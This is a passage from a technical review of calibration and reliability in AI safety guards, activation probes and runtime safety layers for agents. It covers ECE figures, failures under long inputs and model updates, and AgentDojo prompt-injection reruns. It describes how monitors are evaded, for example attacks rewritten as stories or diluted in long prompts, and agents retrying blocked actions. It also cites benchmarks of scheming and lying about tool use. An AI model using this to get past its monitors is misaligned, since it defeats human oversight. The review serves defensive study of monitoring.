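Newer guards are not clearly better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 guards on seven sets of prompts and responses. Two guards from 2024, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, had average ECEs of 9.5% and 10.9%. Two from 2025, Llama Guard 4 and the largest Qwen3Guard, had 12.7% and 13.8%. Ranking has improved, however, and the same Qwen3Guard model was the best of all 13 at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones.

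Llama Guard 4 had an ordinary-looking ECE but a high log loss, 1.69 against 0.47 for Llama Guard 3. Log loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the guard gave to the correct label, so near-certain errors raise it sharply. A guard that scored every text 0.5 would have had a log loss of ln 2, or 0.69. By this measure, Llama Guard 4's probabilities were much worse than no information, even though most of its labels were right. A harmful text with a score very near zero gets past almost any threshold.

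The lowest average ECE, 8.75%, belonged to LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues built themselves. Most guards read a text and predict one label word. LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in the text and measures how well it can fill them in, once on the assumption that the text is unsafe and once on the assumption that it is safe. If x is the text, the harm score is

p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), where s = ln p(x | unsafe) − ln p(x | safe)

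Every word therefore contributes to the score. When Lek and colleagues revealed prompts to the guards a tenth at a time, most guards' scores often jumped from low to nearly certain at a single phrase, while LLaDA-Guard's rose more gradually. The formula assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, so its output still needs a base-rate correction in deployment.

Some guards also wrongly judge a response by its prompt. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 gave blank responses an average 63% chance of being safe after a safe prompt, but 16% after an unsafe one. In each of 250 pairs, Lek and colleagues attached the same safe response to a safe prompt and an unsafe one. Qwen3Guard labelled the response unsafe 42 percentage points more often when the prompt was unsafe. The labels from ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which have separate instructions for judging responses, hardly changed,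 so the fault is avoidable. In an agent's safety layer, the same fault could block a harmless command because the user's request sounded dangerous.

Other results vary widely. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an ECE of 4.3% for a text-and-image guard that outputs only a label, which temperature scaling cut to 1.5%. A guard that reasoned before its verdict gave 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, presumably because the reasoning had already settled the answer. With so few scores in between, an operator has little room to adjust the threshold. When only 1% of harmless cases could be flagged, the reasoning guard kept about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful cases caught), so it missed roughly nine in ten harmful cases or more.

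*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes training that makes guards' scores more stable when only the wording changes. This training cut the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35% to 40%, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 still had an ECE of 23% to 25% on BeaverTails, a set of chatbot responses.

Some developers now train for calibration directly. *ProbGuard* uses the first few words of a response to estimate the risk. Its expected calibration error (ECE) compares the estimate with a target computed from language models' output distributions, so a low value would mean agreement with that target, which is a proxy for observed harm.

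The same score may also mean different things for different types of harm. *PGuard* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each risk category, ranging from about 10% to 99%. A single threshold for all categories would probably be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

### Models whose probabilities are hidden

These measurements require access to the model's label probabilities. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) presents an adjustable threshold on the label probability as an advantage over Qwen3Guard, which by design returns only a label. Other researchers have recovered the probabilities from Qwen3Guard because its weights are public, but they can't do this for most commercial models. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 as guards but couldn't report ECE for either because the interfaces didn't supply the probabilities. Many prompted judges run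 on models like these, so they have no ECE figures.

*CorrectGuard* (2026) works around the problem by training a second model to estimate whether a guard's verdict is right, using only what the guard returns. These second models were good at ranking correct verdicts above incorrect ones on datasets they hadn't trained on, even with a strong guard based on GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. But the second model's probabilities can also be miscalibrated, so they need testing too.

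### From chat text to agent runs

A guard model that is well calibrated on chat text can still be badly calibrated on agent runs. Pham and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen3Guard had an ECE between 2% and 9% on their eight chat tests. They then tested it on ATBench, which contains records of whole agent runs. They also used PolicyGuardBench (agent runs) and DynaBench (conversations), where the guard must apply a written policy supplied with each case.

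| Guard | Main training material | ECE on ATBench | ECE on PolicyGuardBench | ECE on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion parameters) | Chat text | 49.2% | 41.4% | 39.5% |
| AgentDoG (4 billion) | Agent runs | 33.6% | 46.3% | 44.7% |
| PolicyGuard (4 billion) | Policy violations | 45.0% | 15.2% | 8.2% |
| UniGuard (0.6 billion) | One case in several formats | 7.9% | 10.0% | 5.9% |

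On ATBench, Qwen3Guard also had an F1 score of only 9.8%, probably because it labelled nearly every run safe. More surprisingly, AgentDoG had an ECE of 33.6%, even though its developers built it for agent runs and its F1 of 71% was the best in the comparison. An operator who chose it for its F1 score would have good reason to distrust its probabilities.

Pham and colleagues trained their own guard, UniGuard. They had a language model rewrite each of 1,000 safety cases as a conversation, a single-agent run and a multi-agent run. During training, they compared the guard's confidence on one version of a case with the probability it gave the correct label on the other versions, and penalised excess confidence twice as heavily as insufficient confidence. Without this penalty, the ECE on the three benchmarks was between 25% and 38%. Temperature scaling reduced it to 12–22%, still well above the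 figures in the table. However, the penalty treats a confident wrong "safe" the same as a confident wrong "unsafe", although only a wrong "safe" lets a dangerous action run.

Better calibration also let the guard settle more cases without help. Pham and colleagues chose a confidence threshold on development data so that the guard would settle at least 80% of cases and refer the rest to a person or a stronger model. On the new benchmarks, the version without the penalty settled only 34% to 42% of cases, while the full version settled 73% to 78%, much closer to the target. But the full version had a lower F1 on the cases it settled, 75% against 88% on ATBench, so an operator would automate more decisions but those decisions would be somewhat less reliable.

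ATBench presents the complete run, including what happened after each action. A runtime layer has to decide before each action, with less information, and its calibration could differ then.

### NEXUS and its synthetic plans

Hossain and colleagues measured calibration at the right moment, before any tool runs. Their hazard estimator for NEXUS is a logistic regression with nine inputs that describe an agent's plan, such as the number of steps and whether any step is irreversible. On 128 synthetic plans, Platt scaling cut its ECE from 0.085 to 0.013.

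That improvement is large, but it was measured on only 128 plans. The ECE calculation used 15 bins, so each had eight or nine plans on average, and Hossain and colleagues treat the detailed calibration plot as only a rough guide. All the plans came from nine templates, so the test plans closely resemble the training plans. The benchmark has 428 plans, but the stated training, validation and test sets contain 300, 63 and 128, or 491 in total. Since 428 minus 300 is 128, the test set may include the validation plans. This wouldn't affect the Platt scaling, which Hossain and colleagues fitted on part of the training set, but it would weaken their claim to have chosen the thresholds on separate data.

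The estimator was well calibrated but poor at detecting unsafe plans. Used alone with a threshold of 0.70, it stopped none of the 25 safe plans but caught only 38% of the 103 unsafe ones. NEXUS's fixed rules caught 94%, and adding the estimator to them caught no more. The estimator did improve the choice of response. It changed 35 requests for confirmation into blocks, and blocking was the correct response in the benchmark for all 35. So the ECE of 0.013 describes a part of NEXUS that hardly affects whether a dangerous plan gets through.

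### Twenty-three judges on the same instructions

If a judge's probabilities are hidden, researchers can ask it for a numerical score. *What Can Be Enforced?* did this with 23 models, including open, commercial and dedicated guard models. Most received a prompt asking for a risk score from 0 to 100. The study tested them on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were the goals of planted attacks. It measured ranking and thresholds, not ECE.

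The judges' AUROC ranged from 0.660 to 0.858. Larger models weren't consistently better, and the test was too small to distinguish most of the judges. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUROC would have required between 269 and 1,977 instructions, depending on the pair of judges.

There were too few attacks to calibrate a 5% limit on the miss rate, so every judge blocked everything at that limit. At 10%, Gemma-2-9B, a fairly typical judge with an AUROC of 0.813, missed 1% of the attacks and falsely blocked 78% of the user tasks. Much of this is also due to the small sample, because with 17 or 18 attacks in the calibration half, a 10% limit sets the threshold at the score of the lowest-scoring attack. A single attack that looks innocent can therefore make the layer block most ordinary work.

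AUROC depended more on the test set than on the judge. On 60 hand-built tool calls, Gemma-2-9B scored 0.997 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.96. On AgentDojo, with the same prompt, they scored 0.82 and 0.65. Rewording the prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score further, to 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

### Artificial base rates

Test sets contain far more dangerous cases than an agent normally produces, so a low ECE can be misleading. Suppose a guard flags 90% of dangerous actions and 5% of harmless ones, and reports 92.5% confidence in every label. On a test set where half the actions are dangerous, 92.5% of its labels are right and its ECE is zero. If only one action in 1,000 is dangerous, about 95% of its labels are right and its ECE is still only 2.5%. But the guard now flags about 55 harmless actions for every dangerous one, so a flagged action has a 1.8% chance of being dangerous even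 though its harm score is 0.925.

In NEXUS's test set, 80% of the plans are unsafe, so a plan with a calibrated score of 0.70 is less likely to be unsafe than the average plan. If one plan in 1,000 were unsafe, the same score would correspond to a risk of about 0.06% after correcting for the base rate.

A guard model's average ECE also depends on which datasets the researchers include. One of Lek and colleagues' seven sets contains only harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 has a lower average ECE than WildGuard across all seven sets, but a higher one (9.8% against 8.8%) when that set is left out.

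### Disputed labels and different set-ups

ECE counts a guard's prediction as correct when it matches the dataset's label. But datasets and guards define harm differently, so a guard that applies its own policy correctly can look overconfident on a dataset labeled under another policy. Liu and colleagues used only the labels "safe" and "unsafe" because the finer categories didn't match. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

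The labels in the AgentDojo test were based on where an instruction came from, but the judges were asked how risky it was. Judges from seven companies agreed with each other more than with the labels. This could be because the labels are a poor measure of risk, or because the judges make the same mistakes, which other studies have found to be common. The study lacked the independent human labels needed to tell which explanation is right.

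Even with the same labels, results depend on the set-up. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 33.8% for WildGuard, while Lek and colleagues measured 20.6%. For the smallest Qwen3Guard on the same dataset, Lek and colleagues reported 28.8% and Pham and colleagues 4.5%. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", and Lek and colleagues used its strict mode, which counts that label as unsafe. Pham and colleagues may have counted it as safe. If so, this one setting would account for most of the sixfold difference, and an operator would need to know which mode the safety layer will run in before using either figure.

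### Missing context

Whether an action is dangerous often depends on context that the test leaves out. The 132 AgentDojo instructions came without the surrounding conversation or tool output, so the AUROCs describe judges that couldn't see whether an instruction came from the user or from a web page. In the earlier test with paired tool calls, the largest judge's results depended entirely on where the instruction came from.

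NEXUS had the same limit on AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs 176 harmful agent tasks with 176 harmless ones. The two tasks in a pair often use the same tools, and Hossain and colleagues gave NEXUS the list of tools without the user's request. Only 51% of the tasks it flagged were harmful, compared with 50% of the whole set. Recalibration could not have helped, because the plans for harmful and harmless tasks hardly differed.

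Fixed tests also end at the guard model's verdict, so they don't measure how the agent reacts to a block. *What Can Be Enforced?* studied this reaction by rerunning live agents.

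## Experiments that move a monitor to new data or a new model

Fixed tests hold the data and the monitored model constant, but both change in use. The coding agent from the branch-deletion case can illustrate the main ways they change.

- **New inputs.** The agent has handled short requests and now reads whole code repositories along with them. The same things are dangerous as before, but the estimator sees text unlike its training data.
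- **A new base rate.** The agent starts browsing the web, where planted instructions are common. Dangerous actions look the same as before but occur more often. If nothing else changes, the operator can correct the scores exactly with the odds formula given earlier.
- **A new meaning of "dangerous".** The company forbids deleting any remote branch without a ticket. A command that was harmless yesterday is now a violation, although its text is identical.
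- **A new version of the monitored model.** The company fine-tunes the agent's model on its own code and leaves the activation probe alone. The same text now produces different activations, so the probe can score an identical command differently.

Let x be the estimator's input and y be whether the action is dangerous. New kinds of input change p(x) but not p(y | x). A new base rate of dangerous actions changes p(y) but not p(x | y). If the same input comes to mean something different, p(y | x) changes. When the agent's model is updated, the same text produces a different x for a probe, because a probe reads the model's activations. A guard model that reads text still gives the same text the same score, though the updated agent may propose different actions.

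### From short inputs to long ones

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training attacks were under 10,000 tokens long, and the researchers set the thresholds using only short prompts. For the long tests, they placed a harmful request before, after or between the files of large code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

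| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-token probe (20 heads) | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
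| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as a prompted judge | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

These monitors perform similarly on short attacks. On long inputs, some miss nearly every attack and one flags nearly every input, because the probes combine their token scores differently. Suppose tokens in a harmful request score +5, ordinary tokens score −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above zero. A 100-token attack in a 300-token prompt gives an average of +1. In a 900,000-token prompt, the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses the attack. An attention probe also averages token scores, but with learned weights.

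Taking the highest score instead avoids the dilution but makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts. If one ordinary token in a million scores above the threshold, a 300-token prompt has a 0.03% chance of a false alarm, while a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. The rolling-window probe compromises by averaging over ten tokens at a time and taking the highest average. It did almost as well as the probe trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train.

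Solving the length problem didn't solve the others. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the rolling-window probe missed 42% of them and the Flash judge missed 21%. No monitor was best on every kind of input. Sending Flash the 8% of cases where the probe was uncertain gave a lower overall error than using either monitor alone, although the error bars were wide.

Some probes still work on new inputs. *Legible Failures* (2026) describes a probe that detects when a language model has mixed up which fact in its input belongs to which person or thing. Without retraining, the probe detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did on all six models tested, whether the change was new vocabulary, new distracting text or a new amount of interference. When two of these changes were combined, the probe did better on five of the six.

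### A high AUROC and no attacks caught

Gao tested a much milder change, from one set of user tasks to another within AgentDojo, using an agent that ran on Qwen2.5-7B. The monitors gave a score after the agent read a tool result containing a planted instruction and before it acted again, to predict whether it would do what the attacker wanted. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. Gao fixed the models and thresholds before running the test.

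One probe, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 across attempts. It caught none of the 38 successful attacks at the threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, and four at the 10% threshold.

These figures are compatible because AUROC is calculated from every pair of one dangerous and one harmless attempt, while the alarm depends only on the highest scores. Suppose that, of 100 harmless attempts, eight score higher than every dangerous attempt and the other 92 score lower than every dangerous attempt. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that only five harmless attempts exceed is above all the dangerous scores, so the monitor catches none of the dangerous attempts.

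Allowing ten attempts per case raised the threshold further. Gao took the highest score among the harmless attempts in each of 100 calibration cases and, for the 5% setting, placed the threshold at the second highest of those 100 scores.

Other monitors in the same test had the opposite problem and raised too many false alarms. A probe that read only the last token of the request, with its threshold set for at most 10% false alarms, raised them in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. A monitor combining that probe with the visible text and a monitor using the text alone each raised them in 15 cases, or 20.0%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probe would be expected to raise about four false alarms, and the chance of 14 or more would be 0.17%. So the threshold did not carry over to new tasks, even though the agent, the benchmark and the code were the same. The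 text-only monitor failed in the same way, which suggests that the change of tasks caused the failure, rather than anything specific to activations.

The zero detection rate is uncertain. Gao had required at least 40 dangerous cases in advance, got 38, and labelled the test as having insufficient support instead of adding more. Zero out of 38 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. Results also depended heavily on which of the ten attempts Gao used when testing a single attempt per case, with the text-only monitor catching from 5% to 94% of dangerous cases at the 10% setting. The evidence for excess false alarms is stronger because it comes from the 75 cases with harmless attempts.

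Results on two other datasets were much better. The table gives the share of target cases caught by the monitor that combined activations with visible text and by the text-only monitor.

| What the monitor predicts | Combined AUROC | Caught at 5% setting (text only) | Caught at 10% setting (text only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an input is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64.2% (37.8%) | 74.2% (66.6%) |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | 0.935 | 71.9% (61.3%) | 78.2% (74.1%) |
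| Whether an AgentDojo attack will succeed | 0.799 | 2.6% (5.3%) | 57.9% (57.9%) |
| Whether a web agent will fail its task | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

On high-stakes inputs and refusals, the combined monitor stayed within both false-alarm limits. In the refusal test, 207 of the 969 requests also appeared in the training data, but detection rates were only about one point lower on the other 762. High-stakes inputs and refusals are easier targets than an agent's later behaviour. The web-agent test, on ST-WebAgentBench, had 23 independent calibration cases, fewer than the 59 needed for a 5% limit or the 29 for 10%. The monitor therefore never raised an alarm, so a dashboard would have shown a perfect false-alarm rate of zero.

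### Three levels of claim

Gao sorts the claims such experiments can support into three levels. The lowest is *representation accessibility*, which means a probe can rank dangerous cases above harmless ones on unseen data. A high AUROC is enough to show this.

A probe has *restricted predictive value* if adding it to a capable monitor that reads the same text at the same moment improves the monitor's predictions. The claim is restricted because the model computes its activations from that text, so an ideal reader of the text could do at least as well as any probe. A gain shows that the probe improved on the text monitors that were tested, but it is not evidence of hidden information inside the model.

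An operator needs *alarm-policy validity*. The threshold must be chosen on independent data, and the monitor must then stay within its false-alarm limit on new cases and catch enough of the dangerous ones, in a test large enough to show whether it does both. Gao required it to catch 80% of dangerous cases at both settings. Meeting these requirements does not show that an alarm leads to a better outcome, which has to be tested separately.

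The monitors for high-stakes inputs and refusals reached restricted predictive value. The monitors for AgentDojo and the web agent reached only representation accessibility, and none of the four reached alarm-policy validity. Gao doesn't conclude that activation monitors fail in general, and four test settings are too few to show that.

Developers who choose between probes by AUROC may also pick the wrong one. In an exploratory run on the refusal data, Gao trained a probe to rank well only where false alarms are below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. Similar training for the 5% setting reduced the share caught from 71.9% to 57.4%.

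### Robots on unfamiliar tasks

The same problem affects thresholds for robot monitors on new tasks. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a probe that warns before a robot arm fails, for example by dropping a bowl in the wrong place. The robot's controller is a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The researchers held out some tasks entirely and repeated the experiment 14 times with different splits or random seeds.

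An existing conformal method met its false-alarm target in 57% to 71% of runs on familiar tasks, and in at most 21% on unfamiliar ones. Some failures on familiar tasks are normal, because the usual conformal guarantee is an average over calibration sets. Podolinsky and colleagues' own method sets a threshold only when the data support 90% confidence that both the false-alarm rate and the rate of timely warnings meet their targets. When it set one, both targets held in every run on familiar tasks, and the false-alarm target held in 40% to 86% of runs on unfamiliar tasks.

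Part of this apparently large improvement is probably real. But the new method gave no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, depending on the target, so each of its percentages is based on only 7 to 10 runs. The runs it left out were probably among the harder ones, whereas the older method had to produce a threshold for every run. Still, an operator is better off being told there isn't enough data than getting a threshold that doesn't work.

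As with guard models, the share of alarms that are correct still depends on the base rate of failure. Podolinsky and colleagues give a lower limit on that share. For a monitor that catches at least 60% of failures and raises false alarms in at most 20% of successful runs, the limit is 75% if half the runs fail and about 3% if one in 100 does.

### When the rules change

There is much less evidence on changes in what counts as dangerous. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that developers usually train and test image guardrails under one fixed policy. Such tests can't show how a guardrail performs when the policy changes.

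Pham and colleagues added written safety policies to the training data of their guard, UniGuard. Its score on PolicyGuardBench rose from 64.8 to 70.3, but its scores on the other agent and policy benchmarks barely changed. The added policies came from PolicyGuardBench's own training set, so the guard may have learned more about those rules without getting better at applying new ones. Recalibration can't make up for an inability to apply new rules, because it can't separate permitted deletions from forbidden ones that have the same score.

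### When the monitored model is updated

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and froze them. The probes looked for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and requests that the model ought to refuse. Duan then updated the models in twelve ways and ran the old probes on the new activations. With six layers and five versions of each probe, this gave 2,520 comparisons. (The full design had 2,880, but some quantised versions of Gemma weren't publicly available.)

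Five of the updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The rest were fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Developers can keep these weights separate, merge them into the model, or train them on top of a quantised model (QLoRA).

| Update | Comparisons | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC fell below 0.70 |
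|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Unlike fine-tuning, quantisation is meant to preserve the model's outputs, and it seems to largely preserve the activations too. The damage also depended on what the probe detects. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of comparisons for personal data, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusals. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates changed how the model handles personal data, which may partly explain the first figure. But training the model on refusals did little harm to the refusal probe, so retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily ruin the probe that detects it.

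Detection at the low false-alarm rates where alarms operate again changed more than AUROC did. For high-stakes situations, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the share caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by about 12 percentage points. If an operator also keeps the old threshold, the false-alarm rate may no longer be 1%.

The 2,520 comparisons are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the five versions of each probe were trained on overlapping data and merged LoRA damaged almost exactly the same probes as unmerged LoRA. The evidence is essentially four fine-tuning runs on each of two fairly small models. The difference between fine-tuning and quantisation is large enough to hold despite this, but the exact percentages may not hold for other models.

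The repairs were encouraging. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they typically recovered about 98% of the lost performance, so the information was still there but the old probes were reading it in the wrong direction. A cheaper repair needs no labels:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models.
2. Fit a map A that turns the new activations into the old ones.
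3. Apply the map to new activations before giving them to the frozen probe.

In a separate set of 216 comparisons, 105 needed no repair and this method repaired the other 111. Recovering half the lost AUROC counted as a repair, which is a fairly low bar, but typical results were much better. The personal-data probe, which originally scored 0.855, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs of prompts made results worse, as expected if the method works for the stated reason. The operator needs a copy of the old model and still has to check the threshold afterwards.

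Duan also tried to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before testing the updated model. The predictions beat simple averages for new kinds of update but barely beat them for a new model. Duan recommends using the predictions to decide which monitors to check first, and checking monitors after any fine-tuning.

Later results are mixed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes from the original model still worked after distillation, which trains a model on reasoning written by a stronger one and changes it more than most fine-tuning does. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) used unlabelled text to move probes between models, and found that a closer match between the two models' representations didn't mean the probe worked better. An operator who repairs a probe by realigning activations should therefore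 test the probe itself, not only how well the activations match.

### Distrusting the score on unfamiliar inputs

A natural response is for the safety layer to detect unfamiliar inputs, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. It could then block or escalate the flagged actions regardless of their hazard scores.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained guard models on about 85,000 examples that deliberately left out seven kinds of misbehaviour. At a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar harmless conversations, a 9-billion-parameter guard caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe ones. Among the omitted kinds, it caught 83% of replies that tried to control the user, but only 3% of those that hid the use of a tool, 0.6% of those that lied about a missing or failed tool, and none of those that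 contained insecure code.

They then added two measures of unfamiliarity. One was perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts the text poorly. The other was Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a conversation's activations lie from the training average, allowing for how much they normally vary in each direction. The combined score was

S = S_guard + λ × S_unfamiliar

with λ as large as possible without catching fewer of the familiar unsafe conversations. The published average rose from 38.8% to 45.7%, but it includes the familiar set. On the seven unfamiliar sets alone, the average rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. Most of the gain came from jailbreaks, scheming and flattery. For the tool-related lies and insecure code, which are closest to what an agent's safety layer has to catch, detection stayed below 3%.

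Combining the guard with both measures caused many false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the guard alone flagged none of them, while the combination flagged 98%. With Mahalanobis distance as the only added measure, including just 20 Swahili conversations in the detector's training data cut the figure from 98% to 8% without reducing the average detection rate. This is an easy fix once someone has noticed the unfamiliar kind of input, but an agent may meet a new kind every week.

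Unfamiliarity is easier to interpret when it affects nearly every input. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) moved network-security agents to a different dataset. The agents used conformal prediction to list the plausible labels for each input, and this list should rarely be empty. In all twelve tests, it was empty for at least 96% of inputs. An operator can measure this without knowing the correct labels, and a rate this high is a clear sign that the calibration no longer applies. It doesn't identify which of the agents' judgements are wrong, since a model can still be partly accurate on the new data.

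Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that detecting unfamiliar inputs is not the same as detecting errors. One of their image classifiers was right on 93.7% of ordinary test images, and on 80.4% after they changed the brightness by a factor of two. A detector that rejected every altered image would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one. If it accepted every ordinary image, it would also accept the 6.3% that the classifier got wrong.

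Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, which was possible because they knew which images were unfamiliar. They tested it on 27 datasets with two networks each. The most favourable tests used images of objects outside the classifier's categories, where every answer is wrong. Even there, the perfect detector usually missed more than 7% of all errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. With altered or adversarial images, it missed a larger share and also rejected many correct answers. Excellent results at spotting unfamiliar inputs can therefore create false confidence. Guérin and colleagues recommend judging a monitor by whether it rejects wrong answers, and the ranking of existing monitors changed when they did this.

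### Safety gained and availability lost

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* for a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They reported the three measures from the start of the report as shares of all images. Here, safety gain is the share of images where the monitor rejects a wrong answer, residual hazard is the share where it accepts a wrong answer, and availability cost is the share where it rejects a right answer.

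One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the range for a normal approach. Another looked for unfamiliar images, using four properties such as brightness and the amount of edges. A third compared the model's internal values with those from its correct detections in training. The table gives the results on 2,212 images of 79 new runways. The last column, calculated from the others, is the safety gain expected from rejecting the same number of images at random.

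| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Safety gain at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Flight conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 3.9% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 8.2% |

Together, the monitors removed nearly half the hazard, compared with about 40% for random rejection at the same rate. They also rejected 39% of the model's correct answers. On these images, the detector of unfamiliar inputs was hardly better than chance, while the monitor of internal values did nearly twice as well as chance.

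The results changed when Dario and colleagues corrupted the images. Under the heaviest noise, the model was wrong on 81.6% of images. The detector of unfamiliar images rejected everything, which was sensible, while the monitor of internal values caught errors on only 4.7% of images. Under the heaviest fog, the model was still right on about 71% of images, but the detector rejected nearly all of those too. It also missed some harmful changes. Medium frosted-glass blur nearly doubled the error rate, to 38.6%, but the safety gain was only 6.0%. Dario and colleagues accept high rejection rates for rare corruptions, but consider the monitored system's availability too low for safety-critical use.

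These figures treat every rejection as safe, although losing the runway estimate just before touchdown could itself be dangerous. The original definition of safety gain, in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, accounts for such harm by comparing the system's expected future safety with and without the monitor. The gain is negative if the monitor's alarms cause more harm than they prevent. According to the same paper, the three measures hold only for the model and setting in which they were taken. If either changes, the operator has to measure them again.

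## Experiments in which the safety layer is switched on

How much harm a safety layer prevents depends on what the agent does after a block. Recordings made without the layer can't show this, because the dangerous command ran in them. In the branch-deletion case, a blocked agent might have deleted only the local branches, given up, or tried to remove the remote ones another way. To find out, someone has to run the agent again with the layer switched on.

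### How a block changes the data

The two invented agents from *What Can Be Enforced?* differ only in how they respond to a block, but they can need very different amounts of blocking. Each takes two steps, and the estimator gives every action the same score. The first action is dangerous with probability q, and if the layer allows it, the second is harmless. After a block, one agent's new proposal is always harmless, while the other's is dangerous with probability p.

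An operator who accepts no harm must block the first action of both agents. The layer can then stop blocking the first agent, having blocked 1 − q harmless actions on average. It must block the second agent again, which raises that agent's average to (1 − q) + (1 − p). If p and q are both 0.1, the layer blocks an average of 0.9 harmless actions per episode for the first agent and 1.8 for the second.

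The same paper describes another invented agent, which illustrates how a safety layer can make its own estimator miscalibrated. The agent's first proposed action scores 0.8 in 40% of episodes and 0.2 in the rest, and both scores are calibrated. The episode ends if this action runs, but if the layer blocks it, the agent proposes a second action, which always scores 0.2. The true chance that the second action is dangerous is 0.6 if the blocked action scored 0.8, and 0.02 if it scored 0.2.

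Suppose the layer blocks scores of 0.8 and allows scores of 0.2. From the recordings, the operator would expect harm in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of episodes, down from 44% without a layer. But the second proposals add another 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%, so the real figure is 36%. Every episode now contains exactly one action that scores 0.2, and 36% of these actions are dangerous, compared with 20% before the operator switched the layer on.

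A layer that remembers its earlier blocks can block far fewer harmless proposals here. If harm may occur in at most 5% of episodes, the best such layer blocks 0.55 harmless proposals per episode. The best layer that uses only the current score, with the same thresholds at every step, blocks 1.14.

### Live reruns with injected instructions

The paper also reports tests of two safety layers on a working agent, which ran on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in AgentDojo. Every episode contained an injected instruction, and an attack succeeded if the agent carried out that instruction. A judge scored each tool call before it ran, and the layer blocked calls that scored at or above its threshold. One layer used a 3-billion-parameter judge with a threshold of 0.5. The other used a 7-billion-parameter judge with a threshold of 0.7 and blocked far fewer calls.

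| Type of task | Episodes | Successful attacks, no layer | With the lighter layer (7B judge) | With the heavier layer (3B judge) | Calls blocked by the heavier layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 144 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 91% |
| Slack messaging | 105 | 25 | 11 | 3 | 60% |
| Travel | 140 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 62% |
| Office work | 560 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85% |
| All | 949 | 45 | 30 | 4 | 78% |

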